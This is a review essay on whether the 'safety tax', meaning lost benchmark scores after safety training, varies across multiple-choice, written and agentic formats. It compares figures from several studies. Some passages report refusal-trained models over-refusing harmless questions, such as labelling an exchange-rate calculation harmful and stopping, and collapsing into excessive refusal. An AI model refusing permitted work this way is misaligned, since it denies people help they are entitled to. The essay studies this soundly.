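# Does measured capability loss from safety training depend on question format?

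## What safety training is, and how ability is tested before and after it

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse, avoid or resist harmful behaviour. Developers carry it out after the model has learned most of what it knows, and it sometimes lowers the model's scores on tests of ordinary ability, such as mathematics or general knowledge. The size of that drop may depend on the format of the questions. In an early comparison for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-4, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements of a model's answers to train it. On the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams and exam sections, from the law-school admission test to three papers for sommeliers, the average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

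On that evidence, RLHF barely reduced GPT-4's ability, and OpenAI concluded the same. But scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. They fell on 15 of the 28 exams and rose on 13. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, for example, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Some of these changes come from very few questions. The AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers.

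OpenAI left out the free-response parts of the exams, where the model has to write its own answer. It explained that its way of collecting written answers probably favours a model that has learned to follow instructions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 had mainly learned to continue text, so it might have responded to an essay question with another essay question. A higher written score after RLHF could therefore come from following instructions better, with no change in knowledge, and could hide a real loss of ability. RLHF also trained for general helpfulness and safety at once, so even the multiple-choice averages do not isolate the effect of the safety training.

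### The usual training methods

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on refusals, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies that turn down harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples and trained on them for five passes. One version of their data pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while the other contains long chains of reasoning.

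Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known variant is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examines models that developers had trained, by this and other methods, to withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page for the model to read. This is safety training too, although no user has asked for anything harmful.

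In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. For GPT-4, OpenAI supplemented the human judgements by having GPT-4 itself classify replies according to a written rubric. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. It also rewarded the model for answering harmless ones, because an early version had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. Developers often use the methods in sequence. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on refusals with written-out reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with another model as grader. The model is rewarded for four things: checking the request for harm in its reasoning, keeping reasoning and answer free of harmful content, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice.

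The choice of safety training method could affect the results of ability tests. A model trained only on short refusals might also give terse answers to ordinary questions. That would lower its score on long mathematics problems, but perhaps hardly change it on a test that only compares the probabilities the model assigns to four answer letters.

### The safety tax as a number

The literature has two names for the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces "alignment tax" to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021, and the study of a "safety tax" on reasoning models to Huang and colleagues. In both cases the calculation is a subtraction on a fixed test:

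safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A positive result means a loss. The questions, prompts and scoring rules all have to stay fixed, since changing any of them can change the score by itself.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax in this way, and their results show how different a loss can look when measured in points and as a share of the original score. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on safety data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, fell from 73.50% to 72.00%, a tax of 1.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions and requires a written answer, its score fell from 3.33% to 0.79%. That tax of about 2.5 points is not much larger than the one on MMLU, but the model lost roughly three quarters of its correct answers. The two tests ask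 different questions and differ greatly in difficulty, so the contrast cannot be attributed to format. The tax measured here also does not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment, because this model had already been through instruction training beforehand and OpenAI's starting model had not.

Some definitions of the tax count only losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues set it to zero whenever the score stays level or improves. This does little harm for a single large test, but applying it to each exam and averaging the results turns ordinary fluctuation into a tax. For GPT-4's 28 results, plain subtraction gives an average tax of −0.3 points, a slight gain. Counting every rise as zero gives an average tax of 2.6 points for the same results.

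### One conversion in three formats

A multiple-choice question might ask how many litres are in five US gallons and have the model pick from 1.3, 8.8, 18.9 and 22.7. The correct answer is about 18.9. The wrong options match likely mistakes (dividing instead of multiplying, adding, and using the imperial gallon). A model that makes some other mistake will not find its result among the options, which is a hint that the result is wrong.

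In free-response format, the model is given only a question, such as "How many litres are five US gallons?", and writes its own answer. The prompt has no answer choices that could cue the correct answer or reveal a mistake.

In the agentic format, the model completes a task over several steps using tools or software. Here it might receive a workbook in which one American depot logged its fuel in gallons and all the others used litres, along with an instruction to fill in the company's total that doesn't mention converting units. The model has to open the file, notice the odd unit, write a formula that multiplies by 3.785, and save the result in the right cell. It can know the conversion and still fail because it overlooks the column heading.

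### From a multiple-choice answer to a score

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring each option by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the question and the tokens before it. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

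A multiple-choice question can be laid out in several ways. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores "18.9 litres" and the other answers one at a time as continuations. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter here, because they never appear together. In the lettered layout, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters, so the model must also connect its answer with a label. Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid that lists the options without letters and compares the probabilities of their full texts. When full texts are scored, long options tend to score lower, since each additional token lowers the total log-probability. To offset this, an evaluator can divide by the number of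 characters. Another option is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, which corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question.

None of these variants can detect a refusal, a reply that declines to attempt the question, because the calculation only ranks the listed options. A model that would have answered "I can't help with that" is still marked correct if the right letter is the most probable of the four.

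The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then read the chosen letter from it. OpenAI did this with the exams. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, and the evaluators took the letter from it or, in some runs, had the model add a letter at the end. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, searches the reply for a letter with a fixed text pattern and passes malformed replies to a second model. A model that writes its answer can refuse or produce an invalid output, meaning a reply that the scoring procedure cannot read. An evaluator who marks both as wrong will record them as lost ability.

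Guessing complicates any comparison with other formats. With four options, blind guessing earns 25%. A chance-corrected score removes this by subtracting the guessing rate and dividing by what remains:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect paper. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 70%, the corrected score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, a drop of 20 points instead of 15. On written questions, guessing earns almost nothing, so a raw drop of 15 points stays at about 15 after correction.

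### Scoring written answers and finished tasks

The strictest way to score a written answer is to compare it with a key. For the fuel question, a strict key of "18.9" would reject "just under 19 litres". *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, has models fill in a form with named fields and gives credit only if every field matches exactly. It also gives models an explicit way to decline, and sorts replies into correct answers, declined questions and confident errors. This is very useful for measuring a safety tax, because a rise in refusals would otherwise look the same as a rise in mistakes. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes both exact matching and looser measures of how closely the wording overlaps with the reference.

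A second model can check whether a free-form reply matches the reference answer, as in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Recent models, even small ones, agreed with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other, but models that graded without a reference answer did poorly. Longer texts need a rubric. *JFinBench*, for example, scores an essay by the share of key points it covers. OpenAI, however, hired people to grade GPT-4's exam essays.

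Agentic tests mostly score the end result. In the usual loop, as Li and Zhao describe it, the model reads its instructions, the task and the history so far, chooses an action, receives the outcome, and repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. To succeed, it must finish within the limit and its work must pass a check. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares only the resulting spreadsheet with the correct one, so any method that produces the right cells passes. It usually runs each solution on three versions of the file with different numbers, which catches a model that has typed in "18.9" where the task needed a formula. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) allows a small tolerance for numerical cells but requires text to match exactly.

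Test designers must also decide how much of a task has to be right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives models up to 50 turns with a command line, a workbook viewer and a command to submit. It reports both the share of cells needing changes that ended up correct and the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook is correct. On financial modelling tasks, which require changes to more than a thousand cells on average, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.69% on the first measure and 34.00% on the second. If safety training made a model slightly less careful, its score on the second measure could fall noticeably while its score on the first barely changed.

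A question format covers what the model sees, what it has to produce, and how its answer is scored. Researchers can vary these separately. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the same questions in an intermediate format, where the prompt lists the candidate answers but the model still has to write one out. Most comparisons change all three at once. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) read the chosen option from the reply in the multiple-choice version but used a model to judge the open version, and therefore attributes the gap between them to the whole protocol.

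### The competing answers

A format-specific loss is a loss after safety training that is larger in one format than in another on the same content. Researchers disagree about whether such losses exist and why. One view is that the loss is general, and Huang and colleagues did find lower scores on both multiple-choice science questions and written mathematics problems. Another view is that multiple choice hides the loss, which Wen and colleagues observed in models after pruning, the removal of weights to save memory, though not after safety training. Li and Zhao argue that multi-step work magnifies the loss, because a refusal or a malformed command at the start can make the whole task fail. Gringras's results support the suspicion that the test procedure creates much of the difference, since scores on the same questions clearly changed when their format and scoring did. The most cautious position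 is that formats cannot be compared until someone has shown that they measure the same underlying ability, which is called construct equivalence.

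## The view that safety training costs ability in every format

The simplest account of the safety tax is that safety training damages something every test requires, such as the ability to reason through a problem. If so, scores should fall whether the model picks an option, writes an answer or carries out a task with tools, and the losses should be roughly similar in size once the scores are on a comparable scale. Researchers have repeatedly found losses in more than one format after the same training, but it is much harder to tell whether the sizes match.

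### Early losses in small models and gains in large ones

The first well-known losses appeared on both multiple-choice and written-answer tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests compared with GPT-3, the starting model. Two of them, SQuAD and DROP, require the model to read a passage and write a short answer. HellaSwag requires it to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and the French-to-English test requires a full translation. The paper calls these losses an "alignment tax". Mixing the RLHF updates with updates that made the model better at predicting its original training text greatly reduced the losses, and human raters liked the replies just as much. Forgetting is therefore a plausible cause, since the skills recovered when training continued to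 use them.

Two Anthropic papers reported more encouraging results. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that RLHF improved large models' scores on almost all of its language evaluations, but lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Bai, Jones and colleagues did not find the large models' gains very surprising, because large models can learn many skills at once and the researchers regarded good behaviour as another skill.

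Size alone does not protect a model from capability loss, which reappeared in models of 20 and 32 billion parameters after much narrower training. Bai and colleagues had trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so their large models also practised answering questions well, which a model trained only on refusals does not.

### A thousand refusals and three tests

Huang and colleagues isolated the safety step by fine-tuning finished reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on only 1,000 refusals from one of two datasets. Their main model was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the DirectRefusal dataset, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In the SafeChain dataset, the reasoning is several paragraphs long and covers why someone might ask and what harm could follow.

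The ability tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH500 and AIME24, two sets of mathematics problems with written answers. For the other two models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B, GPQA | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
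| s1.1-32B, MATH500 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 87.40 |
| s1.1-32B, AIME24 | 40.00 | 13.33 | 30.00 |
| DeepSeek32B, GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| LIMO32B, GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |

Every score fell after safety training. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three tests than Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary model it was built from. A short course of refusals had therefore erased more than the whole gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by about 7 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal. The SafeChain paper had reported that the training could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues saw no such improvement.

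s1.1-32B became safer as it lost ability. Its share of harmful replies to 1,000 harmful prompts fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal and to 30.8% with SafeChain. LIMO32B lost ability without becoming safer. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while its share of harmful replies rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. That loss came from the training itself rather than from a gain in safety.

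These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. But the results strongly support the claim that a loss can occur in both formats at once.

### The same losses after correcting for guessing

Under DirectRefusal, GPQA lost 23 points, AIME24 27 and MATH500 43. GPQA, the multiple-choice test, lost the fewest points, but guessing limits how far its score can fall. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should still score about 25%. As long as the model kept choosing options, its GPQA score could only fall from 58.59% to around 25%, whereas its scores on the written tests could fall to zero.

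The chance-corrected score comes from a simple model of guessing. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance

and solving for *k* gives the formula from the previous section, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). For GPQA the numbers are:

before: (58.59 − 25) / 75 = 0.448

after: (35.35 − 25) / 75 = 0.138

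share lost: (0.448 − 0.138) / 0.448 = 0.69

By this measure, s1.1-32B lost 69% of its ability to answer GPQA questions. The divisor of 75 cancels, so this is the raw loss divided by the original margin over chance (23.24 / 33.59). On the written tests, where blind guessing scores close to zero, the share lost is the loss divided by the starting score, which is 47% for MATH500 (42.80 / 91.60) and 67% for AIME24 (26.67 / 40.00).

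| Test | Raw points lost | Chance-corrected points lost | Share of raw score lost | Share of score above chance lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 23.2 | 31.0 | 40% | 69% |
| MATH500 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 47% | 47% |
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 67% | 67% |

GPQA goes from the smallest loss to the largest, but only when two changes are combined. Correcting for guessing increases its loss by a third, which puts it between the other two. Expressing the loss as a share of the original score then makes it the largest, because s1.1-32B started only modestly above chance on GPQA but close to the maximum on MATH500. A reader could cite the first column as evidence that multiple choice hides losses, or the last column as evidence of the opposite.

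The chance correction in the last column also assumes that the model always picks an option, which may be false here. If the retrained model sometimes declined to answer, it scored zero on those questions instead of the 25% expected from guessing. A model that declined 40% of the GPQA questions and answered the rest as well as before would also score about 35%. In that case the uncorrected share, 40%, would be the right measure. Huang and colleagues report accuracy without counting refusals, so their scores don't show whether the model declined questions or answered more of them incorrectly.

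AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.00% to 13.33% means the model solved 4 instead of 12. Solving one more would have made the loss 58% instead of 67%, so the difference between GPQA's 69% loss and AIME24's 67% is too small to interpret. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, not just format. GPQA covers physics, chemistry and biology, while the other two tests cover mathematics, so a loss specific to science would look the same as a loss specific to multiple choice.

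The SafeChain results are a reason not to attribute these differences to question format. After training on SafeChain, AIME24 fell the most on both scales, by 10 raw points, or 25% of its score. GPQA fell 7 points, or 21% of its margin over chance, and MATH500 fell 4 points, or 5% of its score. The model and the three tests were the same as before, but changing the training data changed which tests had the largest losses.

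*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reran the experiment, training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. GPQA fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, almost exactly as before. MATH500 fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points, compared with the 43 that Huang and colleagues found. The order therefore changed again, with the multiple-choice test losing more even in raw points. The two studies also report different AIME24 scores for the model before safety training, 40.0% and 26.7%. The rerun capped reasoning and answer together at 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

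The same study offers better support for the general view in a smaller model, s1.1-7B, which took two tests in each format. After DirectRefusal, its multiple-choice scores fell from 39.9% to 25.8% on GPQA and from 28.7% to 11.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its written scores fell from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500 and from 81.0% to 26.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The raw losses were three to five times as large on the written tests, but both multiple-choice scores had fallen nearly to the level of guessing and had little room to fall further. As shares of the score above chance, the losses were about 95% and 92% on the multiple-choice tests, and 87% and 67% on the written ones.

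### Whether short reasoning explains the loss

DirectRefusal trains a model to write one sentence of reasoning and then stop. If the model also does this on harmless questions, its scores will fall in any format that depends on written-out reasoning, even if it has lost no knowledge.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, provide the best evidence for this. They trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on the same kind of one-sentence refusal. The average time it needed for MATH500, GPQA and AIME24 fell from 1,529 seconds to 342. They also took the original model, without any safety training, and closed its reasoning section before it could write anything there. The scores of the two models came out close together:

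| Test | Original model | After refusal training | Original model, reasoning cut off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 54.6 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| MATH500 | 94.8 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| AIME24 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 23.2 |

Removing the reasoning was enough to reproduce the entire loss, so there is little reason to think refusal training destroyed anything else, at least in this model.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found the same mechanism by accident while training gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to stop agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. Some of the example answers had hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, and the software had recorded them as answers without reasoning. Training on these examples taught the model to skip reasoning, and it collapsed. Han and colleagues removed them,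 leaving 12,266 of the 14,222 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the cleaned data still lowered the model's scores on three ability tests by 15 to 35 points, so the faulty examples were not the only problem.

Short reasoning also cannot explain all of Jeung and colleagues' results. After refusal training, their second model, which has 8 billion parameters, took slightly longer on AIME24 (1,500 seconds, up from 1,407) but solved fewer problems (11, down from 16).

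Some of the measured loss comes from models refusing harmless questions. Jeung and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a set phrase, varying only the phrase. MATH500 fell from 90.4% to 47.6% with "I think it's a harmful request", but only to 84.0% with "Let's think about safety first". In one example, the model trained with the first phrase labels a harmless exchange-rate calculation harmful and stops, while the model trained with the second solves it. GPQA fell only from 44.4% to 41.4% with the first phrase. The written test therefore lost much more than the multiple-choice test by any measure, the reverse of the corrected result for s1.1-32B.

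The *Distribution-Grounded Refinement* study proposes a different cause. It hypothesizes that safety data reduces ability when its style is unlike the model's own, because training then pulls the model away from how it normally reasons. The researchers had s1.1-7B rephrase the one-sentence refusals in DirectRefusal in its own words. The model averaged 57.8% on the four ability tests before any safety training, 18.5% after training on the original examples, and 48.7% after training on the rephrased ones. Training on another dataset, R1-ACT, lowered the average to 21.1%, nearly as low as the original refusals did, even though its examples work through each request in three steps: understanding it, assessing the harm, and deciding on a response. Huang and colleagues had suspected something similar, because training on SafeChain, whose examples a related DeepSeek model had written, lowered DeepSeek32B's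 GPQA score by only 1 point.

That evidence is suggestive, but it does not separate style from length, because a reasoning model that rephrases one sentence may well write several in its place. The study also shows that models whose answers to mathematics problems stay closer to the original model's answers keep more of their accuracy. We would expect this under almost any explanation, since a model that has begun to refuse or stop early will also write very different answers. I would be wrong to pick one cause for all models from this evidence.

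If short reasoning causes the loss, then the loss is not general and should disappear on a test that doesn't let the model reason. Jeung and colleagues ran MMLU with a standard software package that usually just compares the probabilities of the answer letters. Refusal training barely changed the scores, which went from 52.5% to 52.7% for the smaller model and from 53.3% to 53.7% for the larger. So a model can lose 16 points on GPQA and none on MMLU, even though both are multiple choice. The difference could also come from content, since MMLU relies more on recall than GPQA does.

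### Methods that report little or no loss

If the loss came with safety itself, no method could avoid it. Several now come close, at least for some models.

Han and colleagues train a model on its own replies. They start with two identical copies. The student sees a harmful request wrapped in a disguise, such as a scene for a film script, and writes a reply. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees the plain request and scores the student's reply token by token:

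penalty = log-probability under the student − log-probability under the teacher

Training lowers this penalty, so the student learns to respond to the disguised request as the teacher would to the plain one. The comparison method has the same goal but fine-tunes the student on refusals the teacher generated in advance.

With those fixed refusals, gpt-oss-20b's scores collapsed on every benchmark. GPQA fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, MATH-500 from 90.6% to 6.8%, and IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions about its form, from 74.1% to 10.2%. The model had almost certainly stopped giving usable answers, so these scores are very weak evidence about what it still knew, although they look like the clearest case of a loss in every format. Its 3.5% on GPQA is 7 correct answers out of 198, and blind guessing would produce about 50. Han and colleagues also note that the model refused far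 too much.

The new method left the same model at 57.6%, 88.4% and 62.1%. Both versions withstood every attack in a test with 83 harmful requests, so the collapse gave no extra protection there. The comparison is imperfect because the version trained on fixed refusals used a learning rate ten times as high. The "minimal" degradation in the paper's title also does not describe every model. Under the new method, Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA and from 80.8% to 59.2% on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen3-4B held steady on both and dropped only on IFEval, by 16 points.

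SAFEPATH, the method of Jeung and colleagues, involves even less training. It teaches the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", and does not train the rest of the reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 400 examples. It kept its AIME24 score but lost 0.4 points on MATH500 and 3.6 on GPQA. Its harmfulness score on one standard test fell from 49.2 to 10.4. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points on GPQA but lost 6.4 on MATH500, more than it lost with ordinary refusal training.

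In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues try to remove the conflict between safety and reasoning mathematically. At each step they work out the update *s* that the safety examples call for and the update *r* that mathematics, coding and other reasoning examples call for. If the two pull in opposite directions, so that their inner product *s·r* is negative, they take out the part of *s* that opposes *r*:

corrected safety update = *s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

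The corrected update cannot make reasoning worse when the step is very small, but real steps are not infinitely small, so some loss can still build up. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five ability tests fell from 65.50% to 64.82%. MMLU rose by about 2 points and the mathematics scores held steady, but LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. Training on STAR-1, a competing set of safety examples, lowered all five scores.

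SAVeR² trains on mathematics and code alongside the safety data, and SAFEPATH did the same with mathematics for its 8-billion-parameter model. An unchanged score may therefore combine a loss from the safety examples with a gain from the extra training. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning data, MATH-500 fell from 92.80% before training to 90.60%, and LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76% to 30.13%. Only the net result matters to a developer, but measuring what safety training does to ability also requires separating out the loss from the safety examples.

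### The argument for a negative tax

Some researchers expect safety training to make models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from the alignment research community, argues that the best safety techniques would also improve ability, because developers would adopt them out of self-interest. Its main example is RLHF. Every leading laboratory uses it, including those with little interest in safety, and GPT-4 is far more useful than the version before RLHF. The essay also credits rewards for individual reasoning steps with improving both reasoning and resistance to attacks in OpenAI's o1 models. The findings of Bai and colleagues on large models also support this view.

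One commenter objected that the helpfulness training within RLHF could explain the whole gain, and expected that a model whose raters ignored harmlessness would be just as capable, perhaps more. The essay's reply was that refusals are a small part of what separates GPT-4 from its earlier version. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection. To do that, someone would have to compare two models with the same helpfulness training, only one of which also had safety training.

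Usefulness also doesn't reliably predict the test scores at issue here. A model that follows instructions is much easier to work with, but GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams barely changed after RLHF. The essay also defines the tax more broadly, as the total extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one, including research and development. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more capable on average even if a safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A higher test score after safety training is therefore a negative tax only if the tax is defined narrowly as the score before training minus the score after. Even then, other parts of the training may have caused the gain.

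## The view that multiple-choice tests hide losses in written answers

A model can pick the correct answer from a list but fail to write it when there is no list. To pick 18.9 litres from four amounts, it only has to assign that option a higher probability than the other three. To write 18.9, it has to assign that answer a higher probability than anything else it might write, including a different number, a vaguer reply or a refusal. Training that disrupts writing could therefore make a model fail many written questions while leaving its multiple-choice scores almost unchanged. A developer who tested only with multiple choice would then report no capability loss from safety training.

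The clearest evidence for this view comes from research on pruning rather than safety training. It shows that multiple-choice tests can hide losses in written answers, but it doesn't establish whether safety training causes such losses.

### The same questions before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues removed half the weights of the open model Qwen3-8B. Their pruning method, WANDA, deletes the weights that seem to matter least, based on their size and how active their inputs are, and does not retrain the model afterwards. The test had 200 reading-comprehension questions in each of nine languages. They used many languages because the same pruning harms some languages much more than others. Accuracy on written answers fell by only 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili, which gave them many failures to study.

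The evaluator put every question to the model in three formats. In open generation, the model was given the passage and the question and wrote a few words, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding). In the intermediate format, the prompt listed the correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model wrote a reply. In option scoring, the evaluator took whichever of the four answers the model rated most probable as its choice.

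The formats start from very different scores, so Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the format's starting accuracy above chance. The average loss was 0.21 in open generation, 0.10 with the candidate answers shown and 0.05 in option scoring. In option scoring, for example, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above guessing. The order of the losses is therefore the same after correcting for chance, unlike the order Huang and colleagues found in s1.1-32B.

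Wen and colleagues tested whether a list of candidate answers helps simply by showing what kind of answer is expected. The list raised accuracy only when it included the correct answer, from 46.9% with no list to 75.8%. Accuracy was 42.2% when the list had only the three wrong answers and 32.1% when it had four unrelated ones.

Averages can't show whether individual answers became harder to write, so the researchers also tracked the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly in both open generation and option scoring. They counted how many of these the pruned model could now answer correctly only when given options. The share was 28% overall, with 50% in Bengali, 39% in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. Because every question started out correct, the count includes losses but no gains. The English figure is probably mostly ordinary turnover, because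 overall accuracy hardly fell and the pruned model must therefore have gained nearly as many correct written answers as it lost. For the other languages, the excess over the English figure is a better estimate of the damage than the full percentage.

### Where the missing answers went

The pruned model still ranked many of these answers near the top, which suggests that pruning had not erased them. Wen and colleagues looked up the first token of each correct answer in the pruned model's ranking of about 152,000 possible tokens. The median rank was 3.5 for questions where the model could now only recognise the answer, and 17 for questions that even the unpruned model had failed. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so a small drop in rank is enough to lose the answer.

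The pruned model could still produce many of the lost answers when it had more than one attempt. On a smaller set of questions, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten attempts also produce some lucky guesses, so it is fairer to compare how often sampling corrected each model's greedy failures. Ten samples recovered about 30% of these failures for the pruned model and about 20% for the unpruned model. The pruned model's rate was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the knowledge may have been lost.

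Including one solved example in the prompt also shrank the gap between the unpruned and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. Wen and colleagues note that the example may have helped partly by clarifying the expected style of answer.

Some of the measured loss in written answers may be a change in wording or precision, and this possibility deserves more weight than the study gives it. In the study's own example, the question is "When were the Azores discovered?" The unpruned model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The study treats the second answer as an error, though it is only less precise, not false. The scoring accepts a reply only if it contains the reference text. Multiple-choice scoring could not detect such a change, and the study does not establish how common it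 was.

The researchers also tested whether the wrong options were too easy to reject, by replacing them with the available answers spelled most like the correct one. With these options, accuracy under option scoring fell from 85.0% to 82.1%, about the same drop as before. The share of questions whose answers the model could only recognise was 26.5%, compared with 27.2% before. This rules out differences in spelling as the explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out implausible options. The wrong options were still answers to other questions, and a place name is easy to reject when the question asks for a date.

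The pattern also appeared in two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (39%) and Phi-3-mini (50%), and on a second set of questions (32%). It did not appear in Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, which lost at least as much in multiple-choice option scoring as in open generation.

### What could carry over to safety training

Option scoring cannot detect a refusal, so it could hide a loss from refusal training in the same way. If the training makes an opening such as "I can't help" more probable on a harmless question, the correct answer may become the second most probable response instead of the first, while remaining well ahead of the three wrong options. This could also explain why refusal training lowered the GPQA score of one of Jeung and colleagues' models but not its MMLU score.

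On GPQA, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, so anything that disturbs its writing can also lower its score. The argument therefore applies mainly to option scoring and is much weaker for multiple-choice tests that let the model reason first, as tests of reasoning models usually do. Results from the intermediate format also support this, since the pruned model could see the correct answer and still lost twice as much as in option scoring.

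Other parts of the mechanism may not carry over to safety training. Pruning deletes weights without targeting any particular reply, whereas safety training makes certain replies more probable. An answer that pruning has made slightly less likely can still appear in ten samples, but a model that has learned to refuse very reliably may refuse all ten times. Refusals are also easier to count separately than plausible wrong answers. The answers in the pruning study were a few words long and supported by a passage. A long mathematical solution can fail at any step, and the rank of its first token is a poor guide to whether the model could still complete it. Wen and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when training follows pruning, and safety training consists entirely of further training.

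### When the loss is intended

Some safety work tries to remove hazardous knowledge altogether, so the evaluator wants a large loss in one subject and has to judge how complete it is. The removal will look less complete than it is if the test hides losses, and more complete if the test scores broken writing as missing knowledge.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biology that could be misused. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The questions contain many shortcuts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question.

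O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly from the remaining 868, which they call robust. They also made a 1,076-question completion version in the cloze layout, which leaves the options out of the prompt. The table compares the unfiltered model with the most strictly filtered one. The last column, calculated here from their scores, gives the loss as a share of the unfiltered model's margin over 25%.

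| Version of the test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share of margin lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| Multiple choice, shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 | 50% |
| Multiple choice, robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 | 47% |
| Completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 | 100% |

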